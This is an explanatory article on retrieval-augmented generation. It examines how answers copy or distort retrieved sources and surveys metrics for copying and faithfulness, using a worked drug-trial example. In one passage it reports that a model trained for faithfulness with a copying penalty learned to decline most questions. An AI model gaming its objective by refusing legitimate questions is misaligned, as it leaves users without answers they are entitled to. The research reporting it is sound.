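# Copying sources or distorting them: the trade-off in answers generated from retrieved text

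## What a system can do with the text it retrieves

In retrieval-grounded generation, which most researchers call retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system fetches documents and a language model uses them to answer a question. Hagen, Mothe and colleagues, in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, the report of a September 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, describe a move in web search from a list of "ten blue links" to a generated text with references. Google's version, AI Overviews, passed 2.5 billion monthly users in June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users*.

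Older search results pages showed snippets in the sources' own words. A generated answer may copy a source's wording or paraphrase it, and readers usually cannot tell which without opening the source.

Systems retrieve documents because a language model's knowledge stops growing when its training ends. The model's weights, which are the numbers set during training, cannot hold later events and work poorly for private or rarely mentioned facts (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, *Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). What a model can state from its weights alone is its parametric knowledge. The retrieved text, called the source from here on, provides additional information. Operators can update it by changing the document collection, without retraining the model (*A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems*, 2025).

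### From the question to the prompt

The system does most of its work before the model starts writing. Before anyone asks a question, it converts web pages, PDFs and tables into clean text and cuts that text into chunks. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest chunks of 300 to 500 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), with an overlap of 10 to 15 percent between neighboring chunks. The system then indexes each chunk by the words it contains, for exact matching, and by its embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings.

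The system first turns the question into one or more search queries, sometimes by rephrasing it or splitting it into parts. It then collects many chunks of text that share the query's terms or whose embeddings point in nearly the same direction as the query's. A slower, more accurate model re-ranks these chunks. In the textbook's sample program, the search returns 200 chunks and the language model receives the best eight. Ideally, the language model then writes an answer with a citation for each claim, or declines to answer if the evidence is weak.

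The system adds the chosen passages to the model's prompt as ordinary text. *R³AG* (2026), a paper on matching questions to search methods, gives a typical layout: an instruction to answer "based on the given document", then the top five documents, each with a number, title and content, then the question. In comparison runs without retrieval, the instruction is to answer from the model's own knowledge.

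Many newer systems run this sequence more than once. In Self-RAG, which van Duijn and colleagues explain, the model can emit a special token partway through its answer, which triggers another search and adds the results to the prompt. However many searches the system runs, the final step is the same: the model produces more text, given the text in its prompt.

### Copying, rewording, combining and adding

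Suppose that someone asks whether a certain drug lowers blood pressure, and that the search returns this invented sentence from a report of a trial:

> "The drug lowered blood pressure in adults under 65 but had no effect in older patients."

Here are three possible answers.

- Answer A: "The drug lowered blood pressure in adults."
- Answer B: "Younger adults saw a benefit; patients over 65 did not."
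- Answer C: "The drug works for patients of all ages."

Answer A copies the first seven words of the source exactly, but it stops there and will mislead a 70-year-old reader. Answer B keeps both halves of the finding without sharing any two consecutive words with the source. Answer C is also reworded, but it contradicts the source.

One model could produce any of the three. A language model writes one token at a time, assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary based on the prompt and the answer so far. An instruction to keep to the documents shifts those probabilities, but the model can still use words that aren't in the documents unless a designer adds a further constraint.

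Models have internal components that carry tokens from the prompt into the output. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) describes these "retrieval heads", which are small parts of a model's attention mechanism. Researchers found them by hiding an answer in a long stretch of irrelevant text and tracing which parts of the model copied it out. The same paper notes that a test for strict copying can miss components that support paraphrase. Developers can also use the prompt to instruct a model to copy. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) told their models to "copy the minimal exact answer span from context if present" and otherwise to use internal knowledge.

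A system has reason to reword a source because nobody wrote the source to answer this particular question. It may be too long, too technical, or full of references to earlier paragraphs that the reader does not have. Sometimes no single passage contains the answer. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) gives the example of a question about the diameter of Jupiter's largest moon. One source identifies Ganymede, a moon of Jupiter, as the largest in the solar system, and another gives Ganymede's diameter as 5,268 km. To answer, a system has to combine the two and infer that the largest moon in the solar system must also be Jupiter's largest.

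Additions come from parametric knowledge, which a model can still use when it is given retrieved text. Farahani and colleagues planted false answers in the text they gave to three small models. When the planted sentence addressed the question directly, the models almost never gave the true answer. When the false answer appeared in a vague sentence with no real connection to the question, the models tended to answer from memory. The experiment shows that both retrieved text and memory remain available while a model writes, but not how often models rely on each in ordinary use, because the researchers picked questions on which both behaviors were possible. A single sentence can combine the two sources with no sign of which part came from which.

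### Faithful, factual, reproduced

The terms "extractive" and "abstractive" come from research on automatic summarization. Extractive text consists of words from the source in their original order, while abstractive text uses words and sentence structures that do not occur in the source. Most real answers fall between the two. Answer A is extractive, while B and C are abstractive, which shows that the terms describe an answer's wording, not its accuracy.

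Accuracy covers both faithfulness and factuality. An answer is faithful if the source supports it, whether or not the source is right, and factual if it is true. The usual test of faithfulness is whether the source entails the answer, meaning that the answer must be true if the source is. Answer B passes this test and C fails. Answer A passes if "in adults" means "in some adults", but not if it means adults in general, which is how most people would read it. A copied fragment can therefore pass a literal check and still mislead.

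Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, separated the two ideas in a study of one-sentence news summaries. They did not count paraphrases, or anything a reader could infer from the article, as errors. They divided errors into intrinsic ones, which misrepresent material in the document, and extrinsic ones, which add material from outside it. The error in Answer C is intrinsic. An extrinsic addition can be true. For example, one article covered a London mayoral race without mentioning the year, and the published summary correctly supplied "2016". Maynez and colleagues favored tolerating true additions but acknowledged that the field had no consensus. Among the systems they tested, over 90 percent of extrinsic additions were wrong, so few would have qualified.

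Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) formalize the distinction in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. They write *R* ⊨ *c* to mean that a reference text *R* gives sufficient evidence for *c*, a single claim in an answer.

- The answer is unfaithful if it contains any claim *c* for which *R* ⊭ *c*.
- The answer is factually wrong if it contains any claim *c* for which *R* ⊨ ¬*c*, or any specific, checkable claim that is false.

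A correct answer with a true extra detail is unfaithful but not wrong, so the two criteria give different results for it. In their experiments, Valjakka and colleagues use a short answer key as *R* and treat a conflict with it as a factual error. A conflict with a retrieved web page is not necessarily a factual error, because the page may be wrong. If the trial report in the example had the wrong numbers, Answer B would be faithful but false. Valjakka and colleagues observe that evaluators of retrieval-grounded systems often want to measure faithfulness.

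Papers use "factuality" and "faithfulness" inconsistently. Some older papers write "factuality" when they mean faithfulness to a source. In work on reasoning models, "faithfulness" can also mean that a model's written reasoning reflects the process that produced its answer, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025).

Reproduction is output that repeats a source's expression, word for word or closely enough to raise a legal or ethical concern. Copyright lawyers also use the word for copies a system makes internally. The US Copyright Office, in a 2025 report excerpted by the Copyright Clearance Center, wrote that RAG "also involves the reproduction of copyrighted works". Changing the words does not necessarily remove the concern. According to *Generative AI Meets Copyright Scrutiny*, a summary of the same report by the law firm Sidley,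 the Office thought RAG less likely to be "transformative" (a consideration that favors fair use in US law) when its purpose is to summarize or abridge protected works. Publishers have sued over both reproduced text and summaries.

### Five levels between an extract and a free answer

The terms "extractive" and "abstractive" are too coarse to describe what a designer can ask a system to do. Worledge and colleagues define five levels, based on how each sentence of an answer, *u*, must relate to the set of source quotes cited for it, *Q*. The examples in the last column apply their definitions to the blood-pressure sentence.

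| Level | What a sentence may do | Required relation | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extracts | Repeat a passage of the source and nothing else | *u* is the quote | "The drug lowered blood pressure in adults under 65 but had no effect in older patients." |
| Quotation | Set exact quotes, in quotation marks and true to their context, among a few linking words | *Q* ⇔ *u*, with the quotes inside *u* | In the trial, the drug "lowered blood pressure in adults under 65" but "had no effect in older patients". |
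| Paraphrase | Change the wording but neither drop nor add information | *Q* ⇔ *u* | The drug brought blood pressure down in adults younger than 65 and did nothing for older patients. |
| Entailed answer | Drop information and draw conclusions, but add no new claim | *Q* ⇒ *u* | The drug's effect differed by age group. |
| Answer with unsupported additions | Mix supported claims with claims that have no citation | *Q* ⇒ the cited part of *u* only | The drug's effect differed by age group, and arteries stiffen with age. |

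Worledge and colleagues call the last level "abstractive", using the word more narrowly than usual. Ordinary search results are at the first level, and a chatbot without citations is at the last. Most earlier research on cited answers aimed for the fourth. The levels measure how freely a system uses the retrieved text, not how good its answers are, and the researchers later had people judge systems built for each level.

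The three sample answers do not fit the scale neatly. Answer A has the exact wording of its source but would fail as a quotation, because a quotation has to stay true to its context. Answer B belongs with the entailed answers rather than the paraphrases, because "a benefit" is vaguer than "lowered blood pressure" and so loses information. Answer C, with a citation to the trial report attached, satisfies none of the five definitions.

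### The supposed trade-off

Given a fixed set of questions, each with its own sources, one can measure how much of each answer's wording comes from the sources and how much of its content they support. The supposed trade-off is that answers that copy less are also less well supported. *FEQA* (2020), a paper on checking summaries, stated that extractive summarizers are largely faithful because they copy, and that the abstractive models of the time struggled to be faithful without copying. The pattern persists in recent models. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) found in *Copying Is Not Grounding* that sentences these models write themselves lack support 2.3 to 4.4 times as often as sentences they copy.

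Systems that copy less tend to be less faithful, but this doesn't show that no system can copy less without becoming less faithful. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) treated that stronger claim as open in *Faithful or Extractive?* and asked whether a single system could be both more abstractive and more faithful than an ordinary baseline.

One question is whether rewording causes errors. A correlation between new wording and errors isn't enough to tell, because answers in new words often also merge passages, draw inferences or bring in outside knowledge, and any of those could cause the errors. The five levels help separate these causes. Moving from quotation to paraphrase changes the wording but must keep the information the same, so errors that appear at that step come from rewording. Moving from paraphrase to the later levels also changes what the answer may leave out or add.

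Whether copying causes harm is a separate question, and avoiding one harm can increase another. Answer A misleads because it copies too little. Copying the whole sentence would fix the omission, but it would also repeat more of the author's expression and give the reader text that may not fit the question well.

Answer B shows that a single sentence can avoid both copying and distortion, but this is weak evidence that a system can, since the model that wrote B might write C for the next person who asks. A system can also score well on both counts by saying almost nothing. "Researchers tested the drug" is faithful and barely copied, but it doesn't answer the question. When Pham and colleagues trained a model to maximize faithfulness with a penalty for copying, it learned to decline most of the questions in one of their tests.

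## How copying is measured

Most measures of copying compare an answer with its source and count the words, or runs of words, that appear in both. They need no human judges, so researchers can apply them to thousands of answers. The main ones come from research on summarization, where the source is a news article. The calculations below ignore capitalization and punctuation.

### New word sequences

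An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words. The simplest measure is the percentage of an answer's n-grams that do not occur in the source, reported separately for single words, pairs, triples and so on. Five of the eight words in Answer C, "The drug works for patients of all ages", are new (62.5 percent). Of its seven word pairs, only "the drug" occurs in the source, so 86 percent are new.

Longer n-grams are very sensitive to small edits. *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Dreyer, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a source that begins "the supreme court" and continues "reserved its verdict on a batch of pleas which have raised questions". The generated text changes "verdict" to "decision" and "which" to "that", and keeps the rest. Only two of its 15 words are new, but eight of its 12 four-word sequences are, so someone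 who looked only at four-word sequences would mistake a lightly edited copy for mostly original text.

New wording isn't necessarily good wording. Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, collected 8,618 judgments from expert writers on passages by people and by models. About 91 percent of the expressions in the top quarter for n-gram novelty did not strike the experts as creative. In text from open-source models, more novel wording tended to suit its context less well. The study measured novelty against text that models train on, not against a retrieved document, but in either case a high score can come from an apt paraphrase or an odd one.

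### Coverage and density

Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*, introduced coverage and density to describe 1.3 million news summaries from 38 publishers. Both start from a list of copied fragments, which a simple procedure finds:

1. Start at the first word of the answer and look for it everywhere in the source.
2. If it occurs, take the longest run of words that matches from there on, record that run as a fragment, and jump to the word after it.
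3. If it does not occur, mark the word as new and move on by one.
4. Repeat until the answer ends.

For Answer C, the procedure records "the drug", skips "works" and "for", records "patients", and skips the last three words. That leaves two fragments, of lengths 2 and 1.

Write |*f*| for the number of words in a fragment and |*A*| for the number of words in the answer. Then, adding up over all fragments:

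- coverage = Σ |*f*| / |*A*|
- density = Σ |*f*|² / |*A*|

Answer A is a single seven-word fragment, so its coverage is 7/7 = 1.0 and its density is 49/7 = 7.0. Answer B ("Younger adults saw a benefit; patients over 65 did not") has ten words and shares three isolated ones with the source: "adults", "patients" and "65". Its coverage and density are both 3/10 = 0.3. Answer C has coverage of 3/8 = 0.375 and density of (4 + 1)/8 = 0.625. B and C therefore have similar scores, although B is faithful to the source and C contradicts it.

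Because a fragment can be a single word, coverage is the share of the answer's words that occur anywhere in the source. This equals 1 minus the share of new single words, so coverage adds nothing to that older measure. Density is more useful because it also reflects the length of the copied runs. If a 20-word answer has ten words in common with its source, coverage is 0.5 whether those words form one run or are scattered. Density is 100/20 = 5 for a ten-word run and 10/20 = 0.5 for ten single words. *DESCGEN* (2021), a dataset of short descriptions of people and things, has high coverage and low density, so its descriptions share much of their vocabulary with their sources but few long phrases.

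Density is an average over every word in the answer, where a copied word counts for the length of its fragment and a new word counts for zero. *PeerSum* (2022), a dataset of summaries of peer reviews, incorrectly describes it as the average length of the copied fragments, as do other papers. Grusky and colleagues give the example of a ten-word summary with copied fragments of three and four words. The average fragment is 3.5 words long, but the density is (9 + 16)/10 = 2.5.

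Density also has no fixed upper limit. Answer A copies everything and scores 7, whereas a 50-word answer that copied everything would score 50, so density is unreliable for comparing answers of very different lengths. A few long copied fragments can also raise density when the rest of the text is new. *PeerSum* has lower coverage than three similar datasets but longer copied chunks, which the paper attributes to reviewers' long phrases, such as technical terms.

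In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied the two formulas to retrieval-grounded generation, calling them copy coverage and copy density. They measured both for six models' answers to 839 questions, each with its own source text.

### Longest common subsequence

Density drops sharply when a writer changes a word in the middle of a copied run. An exact copy of the Supreme Court sentence would have a density of 15. The two substitutions break it into fragments of five, five and three words, and density falls to 59/15, or about 3.9.

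The longest common subsequence is much less sensitive to such edits. It is the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing its length by the length of the answer gives a ratio between 0 and 1. For the edited Supreme Court sentence, the ratio is still 13/15, or 87 percent, despite the substitutions (Dreyer and colleagues miscounted and print 12/15).

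Reordering has the opposite effect. Suppose an answer to the blood-pressure question reads "In older patients the drug had no effect". Every word comes from the source, in fragments of three, two and three words, so coverage is 1.0 and density is 2.75. But the source puts "in older patients" last, so the longest subsequence is "the drug had no effect", five words out of eight, and the ratio is only 0.625. A system that copies whole passages and shuffles them could score quite low on this ratio.

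Allowing gaps in a match also causes a problem with long sources, because common words can appear in the same order by chance. Dreyer and colleagues adjusted one model to avoid copied phrases when summarizing CNN and Daily Mail articles. At the strongest setting, only 12.6 percent of the summaries' four-word sequences came from the articles, but the subsequence ratio was still 67.4 percent. Some of that overlap is probably chance rather than disguised copying.

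Unlike the longest common subsequence, the longest common *substring* allows no gaps. For the edited Supreme Court sentence, it is five words long.

### MINT

Dreyer and colleagues combined these approaches into a single score, MINT (Metric for lexical independence of generated text):

MINT = 1 − hmean(*p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃, *p*₄, *lcsr*)

Here *p*ₙ is the share of the answer's n-grams that occur in the source, *lcsr* is the subsequence ratio, and hmean is the harmonic mean, which is the number of values divided by the sum of their reciprocals. A score of 0 means the answer is copied from the source in the original order, and a score near 100 percent means it shares almost nothing with the source. Dreyer and colleagues left density out because it has no upper limit, and they wanted a score on the same scale as a faithfulness rate so that they could combine the two.

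For the edited Supreme Court sentence, the five values are 0.87, 0.71, 0.54, 0.33 and 0.87. Their ordinary average is 0.66. The harmonic mean, which gives more weight to low values, is 0.58, so the MINT score is 42 percent. The subsequence ratio limits how much the score rises when small edits break up a copied run, and the n-gram shares count copied phrases that appear in a new order.

If any of the five values is zero, the harmonic mean is zero or undefined. This happens often because many short, heavily reworded answers share no four-word sequence with their source. Dreyer and colleagues avoid the problem by smoothing. They replace each n-gram count with the average of that count, the smoothed count for n-grams one word shorter, and the raw count for n-grams one word longer. The table omits smoothing so that readers can check the figures by hand.

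| Measure | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New single words | 0% | 70% | 62.5% |
| New word pairs | 0% | 100% | 86% |
| Coverage | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| Density | 7.0 | 0.3 | 0.625 |
| Subsequence ratio | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.375 |
| MINT, unsmoothed | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Does the source support it? | Only if "in adults" means "in some adults" | Yes | No |

MINT scores also depend on how much source text the evaluator supplies. Dreyer and colleagues scored the same human-written summaries against news articles cut to a combined 500 words, and then to 800. The average score fell from 78.2 to 72.8 percent because the extra text contained more of the summaries' wording. Retrieval systems differ in how many passages they pass to the model, so a system that retrieves more can appear to copy more.

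### A 2026 reformulation

Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization*, object that the share of new n-grams ignores the lengths of the two texts. A 20-word summary with half its words new gets the same score whether the source has 100 words or 10,000. They propose a measure called Summary Abstraction (SA):

SA = 2*SO*/(*S* + *O*) × (1 − *c*)³

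*S* is the summary's length in words, *O* is the source's length, and *c* is the share of the summary that overlaps with the source. The first factor is the harmonic mean of the two lengths. Reference Abstraction applies the same formula to a human-written summary. A third measure, the Abstraction Ratio, leaves out the lengths and divides the model's (1 − *c*)³ by the human writer's. A ratio above 1 means the model reworded more than the person did.

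The length factor has less effect than the objection suggests. For a 20-word summary, it is 33 with a 100-word source and 40 with a 10,000-word source. Once the source is much longer than the summary, the factor is close to twice the summary's length, so SA mostly rewards longer summaries. Cubing spreads out the scores of texts that copy nearly everything. Going from 95 to 98 percent overlap, for example, cuts the cubed term by a factor of about 16. Cubing doesn't change how texts rank by their share of new wording. For the blood-pressure answers, SA is 0 for A, 4.2 for B and 2.6 for C. The gap between B and C has grown, but it is still unrelated to the error in C.

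Katwe and colleagues tested the measures on 50 articles from each of two news collections, with four older summarization models. SA separated the two models that mostly copy from the two that reword more, but so did plain word overlap. On the first collection, the copying models took 97 percent of their words from the article, while the others took 68 and 71 percent.

Katwe and colleagues also use the Abstraction Ratio for word pairs to sort summaries by "hallucination risk", rating anything above 2 as high. Because the ratio is cubed, a model passes 2 when its share of new word pairs is just 26 percent larger than the human writer's. One model, Pegasus, exceeded 2 on 22 of the 50 CNN and Daily Mail articles, where the human summaries copy heavily. Nobody checked whether those 22 summaries contained errors. The risk bands are therefore untested, and they would flag a faithful paraphrase as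 readily as an invention. The researchers acknowledge that their measures capture only surface wording and that they chose the exponent by experiment.

### What word overlap cannot see

None of these formulas accounts for quotation marks or credit. The quotation in the table of five levels, which begins "In the trial, the drug", has coverage of 0.95 and density of 13.6. Deleting its quotation marks and citation would change neither number, though it would matter a great deal to a reader or an author. *COPYBENCH* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes plagiarism, a failure to give credit, from copyright infringement, the unauthorized use of someone's expression. An overlap score cannot establish either one. A long passage with a proper citation might infringe copyright without being plagiarism, and an uncredited paraphrase of facts might be only plagiarism.

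Some overlap is unavoidable. Answer B could hardly omit "65", and an answer about the Supreme Court needs the court's name. *Project Alexandria* (2025) used language models to restate the content of scientific abstracts and then searched for shared 11-word sequences. The researchers inspected the passages with the most overlap and found that most of the identical segments were stock phrases of scientific writing.

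One remedy is to ignore short matches. Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, compared chatbots' output with ten terabytes of web text and counted only matches of at least 50 characters. Even these were a mixture of rare memorized strings and common idioms. The researchers also discounted text that the model could have picked up from the user's prompt, and ran the same test on human writing to see how much overlap occurs without a model. In all three kinds of writing they tested, the median human text contained no match of 50 characters or more.

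*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) uses six scores to measure how much language models reproduce from novels. One of them adds up copied runs of at least six words. This minimum filters out names and idioms, but it can also miss extensive copying. The edited Supreme Court sentence has 13 of its 15 words copied, yet it scores zero because its longest copied run is five words. It also contains no 50-character match. The other scores, which include word overlap and the longest common subsequence, can detect copying in such a sentence.

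A text can also copy another's structure in entirely new words. A retold novel may keep the plot, the characters and the order of events without sharing a long phrase with the original. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) describes a framework in which language models compare two stories on their sequence of events, overall architecture, turning points, handling of time and how their plot threads come together. The framework combines the results into one judgment of plot similarity, giving most weight to the sequence of events and the architecture.

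### Scoring the two kinds of copying separately

Chen and colleagues built CopyBench to measure both verbatim copying and the copying of plot and characters. The benchmark tests memorization of copyrighted fiction, so the prompt includes at most a short opening, not the text the model might copy.

The benchmark tests literal copying by giving the model 200 words from one of 16 novels and an instruction to continue. It compares the output with the next 50 words of the book using ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest common subsequence. An output counts as a copy if it scores above 0.8, which allows for small changes. In one example, an output scored 0.83 even though the model dropped "muslin" from a list of fabrics and altered a few phrases. The benchmark reports the share of outputs above the threshold rather than the average score because most outputs barely resemble the book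 and a few match it almost exactly.

The test for non-literal copying uses 118 novels. GPT-4 reads a study guide's plot summary of each novel and lists 20 significant events and the characters' names. The model being tested receives an opening based on one of the early events and a request for an original story. A smaller model, Flan-T5-XL, then checks each 128-token segment of the story for the listed events, and a simple text search looks for the characters' names, excluding any that were in the prompt. The benchmark reports the share of stories that overlap with the book in more than five events and the share that overlap in more than three characters.

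Chen and colleagues had people check 82 of the stories. The name search closely matched their judgments, with an F1 score of 0.94 (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases found). Event detection was weaker, at 0.76. It found 87 percent of the events that people found, but only 68 percent of its detections were correct, so it tends to overstate copying. The separate score is still useful because some models that almost never copied a passage did reproduce events and characters.

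The event score would not work well for most answers generated from retrieved text. A novel's author invents its events, but the events in a news report or a clinical trial are facts, which copyright generally does not protect. An answer about the blood-pressure trial has to repeat the trial's findings to be faithful, and this would increase the event score as if it were copying.

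## How faithfulness is measured, and why the measures favour copying

Word overlap cannot separate Answer B, which the source supports, from Answer C, which the source contradicts. A faithfulness metric is meant to separate them by estimating how well the source supports each answer. Researchers have built these metrics from trained classifiers, automatic question answering and prompted language models, and they test them all against human judgments. The results have often been disappointing. *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries* (2025) cites two comparisons in which most metrics agreed poorly with people about errors in summaries.

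### Human judgments

The simplest method is to have someone read the source and the answer and judge whether the source supports the answer. Annotators can also mark the exact words that lack support, as they did for RAGTruth, a 2024 collection made for retrieval-grounded generation. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a large collection with word-level labels for several tasks, including summarization. RAGTruth's creators found that a model trained on good labels of this kind detects errors better than one that is only prompted. An evaluator can also use the marks to compute the share of answers with at least one error, or the share of words in error.

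Those two shares can be very different. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o, rather than people, to mark unsupported words in more than 100,000 summaries by four small models. The largest model included an unsupported passage in 17 percent of its summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. On average, only 8 percent of the tokens in those summaries were unsupported, but a yes-or-no label would count each whole summary as unfaithful.

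In Answer C, an annotator would probably mark "patients of all ages". Answer A's fault is an omission, so it has no obviously false words to mark. Annotators might disagree about "a benefit" in Answer B, which assumes that lower blood pressure is good for these patients. *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021) points out that there is no standard for whether inferences and world knowledge count as supported, so the labels depend on who annotated each dataset.

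People also agree only weakly when they judge faithfulness. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019), Kryściński, McCann and colleagues asked crowd workers to check 100 summary sentences against the original articles, with three workers per sentence. The workers' agreement was 0.16 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.25 when a model highlighted the relevant passages.

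Annotators seem to disagree more about reworded text. *FEQA* reports the share of annotators who agreed with the majority on sentences from several summarization systems. For the best system, 95 percent agreed on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, which copied heavily, and 70 percent on summaries of BBC articles, which reworded almost everything. The BBC summaries also contained more errors, so rewording may not be the only cause of the disagreement. Still, a metric's measured accuracy on reworded text depends partly on whose labels it is compared with.

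### Entailment classifiers

An entailment classifier estimates whether a source entails a claim. General-purpose versions did badly on summaries. Kryściński and colleagues trained a classifier on a standard entailment dataset. With supported and unsupported sentences weighted equally, its accuracy was 51.5 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

They therefore built a specialized classifier, FactCC, which reads a whole article and one summary sentence. Human labels were too expensive, so they generated about a million training examples from news articles:

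1. Pick a sentence from an article at random and label it consistent.
2. Translate it into another language and back, which rewords it lightly, and label the result consistent too.
3. Take the sentences from the first two steps, swap a name, number or pronoun or change a negation, and label the results inconsistent.
4. Duplicate or delete a few words at random, so that the classifier learns to tolerate clumsy output.

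FactCC reached 74 percent accuracy on 503 sentences that the researchers had labeled by hand. Most of its mistakes involved common sense. It also missed errors that depend on several summary sentences, because it checks each one separately.

Every supported claim in this training data is a source sentence or a close rewording of one, so FactCC was not trained on valid sentences that merge two passages or draw a conclusion. That was reasonable in 2019, when most models paraphrased single sentences. But *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022) concludes that FactCC cannot correctly classify highly abstractive summaries.

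Goyal and Durrett (2020), in *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment*, broke the problem into smaller pieces. Their metric, DAE, splits a sentence into its grammatical links, such as the link between a verb and its subject. A classifier estimates whether the source supports the relationship that each link expresses, and the sentence's score is the average:

F(*h*, *x*) = (1/|*d*(*h*)|) Σ F(*a*, *x*)

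Here *x* is the source, *h* is the generated sentence, *d*(*h*) is its set of links, and the sum runs over every link *a*. Strictly, one unsupported link makes the whole sentence unfaithful, but a long sentence with one serious error can still score well because the link scores are averaged. Goyal and Durrett tried using the lowest link score instead, but found it very unstable.

DAE's training labels came from paraphrases. Links in an accepted paraphrase counted as supported, and new links that appeared only in a paraphrasing model's worst attempts counted as unsupported. Goyal and Durrett checked 100 sentence pairs by hand and agreed with 82 percent of the labels. The wrong labels tended either to mark valid synonyms and reorderings as unsupported, or to mark links as supported when they matched the source exactly but in the wrong context. Both kinds of mistake favour copying. Extra training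 data with synonyms fixed much of the first problem, raising accuracy on a synonym test from 83 to 96 percent.

One-way inferences are also rare in paraphrase data, so DAE would be trained on few of them. For example, a sentence about the Australian prime minister John Howard entails that Howard is a political representative of Australia, but the second statement is not a paraphrase of the first.

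Both metrics would probably pass Answer A in the blood-pressure example, because it looks like a source sentence with the end cut off and all of its links occur in the source. DAE checks only the links in the answer, so it cannot detect omissions. Answer B contains little that either classifier could match to the source. In Answer C, the links in "patients of all ages" should fail, but the link between "drug" and "works" might pass, which would raise the average.

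Two newer classifiers, AlignScore and MiniCheck, remain in use. AlignScore is a language model trained on several related tasks, including entailment and question answering. It splits the texts into parts, scores the parts and combines the results. *MiniCheck* (2024) trained a small model on realistic errors that GPT-4 generated, which taught it to check each fact in a claim and to recognize when a claim draws on several sentences. The model matched GPT-4's accuracy on the LLM-AggreFact benchmark at one four-hundredth of the cost.

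Long sources cause a further problem, because many classifiers can read only a short passage at a time. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, use a common workaround. For each sentence *s* of the summary, they find the *K* most similar sentences in the source and add *w* neighboring sentences on each side, which gives *K* snippets, *d*₁ to *d*ₖ. They then compute

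score(*s*) = max M(*s*, *d*ₖ)

where M is any metric and the maximum is over the snippets. The summary's score is the average over its sentences.

Because the best single snippet decides the score, a sentence that correctly combines two distant passages can score poorly. The answer about Jupiter's largest moon would have this problem if the two facts it combines were far apart in a long source. The score also depends on the size of the snippets. Mujahid and colleagues used AlignScore to score human-written summaries of legal judgments. The same summaries averaged 0.36 when the snippets included no neighboring sentences and 0.64 when they included two on each side.

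### Checking by question and answer

FEQA uses questions to check a generated answer against its source. It hides a name or noun phrase in a generated sentence, and a language model writes a question whose answer is the hidden phrase. A second model answers the question using only the source. FEQA then measures the word overlap between the two answers with F1 and averages the scores over all the questions. In one example, a summary named the wrong footballer as returning from injury. When asked who could return, the second model found a different name in the article, so the score fell.

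The table works through the blood-pressure answers by hand, assuming plausible questions and sensible replies from the source.

| Answer | Question | Hidden words | Reply from the source | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | What lowered blood pressure in adults? | the drug | the drug | 1.0 |
| A | What did the drug lower in adults? | blood pressure | blood pressure | 1.0 |
| A | In whom did the drug lower blood pressure? | adults | adults under 65 | 0.5 |
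| B | Who saw a benefit? | younger adults | adults under 65 | 0.4 |
| B | What did younger adults see? | a benefit | lowered blood pressure | 0 |
| B | Who did not see a benefit? | patients over 65 | older patients | 0.4 |
| C | What works for patients of all ages? | the drug | the drug | 1.0 |
| C | Whom does the drug work for? | patients of all ages | adults under 65 | 0 |

The averages are 0.83 for A, 0.27 for B and 0.5 for C, so the contradiction outscores the faithful paraphrase. C would score 0 if the second model detected that the source does not answer the first question about C. The method partly detects the omission in Answer A, which DAE cannot do.

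B scores low because the metric matches words, and the same problem occurred in practice. In the FEQA paper's manual check of 100 questions, the metric penalized a correct reply in 16 percent of cases because its wording differed, as with "Donald Trump" and "the President of the United States Donald Trump". This was more common in abstractive summaries. FEQA still agreed with human judgments better than the alternatives available in 2020. Its correlation with human scores was 0.32 on CNN and Daily Mail summaries and 0.26 on the more heavily reworded BBC ones. Simple word overlap had a correlation of about 0.12 on the first set and no significant correlation on the second.

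Later versions have not necessarily done better. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, found that when people corrected summaries, the summaries' scores on a successor called QuestEval did not meaningfully improve.

### Language models as judges

A developer can also give a general-purpose language model the source and the answer and have it rate how well the source supports the answer. In G-Eval, a widely used version, the model writes out reasoning steps before giving a score. This avoids the narrow training data of the older classifiers, and a capable model should rate Answer B as a fair summary but not Answer C. Its rating of Answer A would probably depend on whether the prompt tells it to check literal support or the impression a reader would get.

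The limited evidence on whether language-model judges agree with people is encouraging. *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries* found that a language-model judge's scores correlated with human judgements at least as well as those of FactCC, DAE and a question-answering metric. Ramprasad and Wallace compared six metrics on flawed summaries and their human corrections, and found that GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, was the most reliable. It scored the corrected versions higher, and its scores barely changed after harmless edits.

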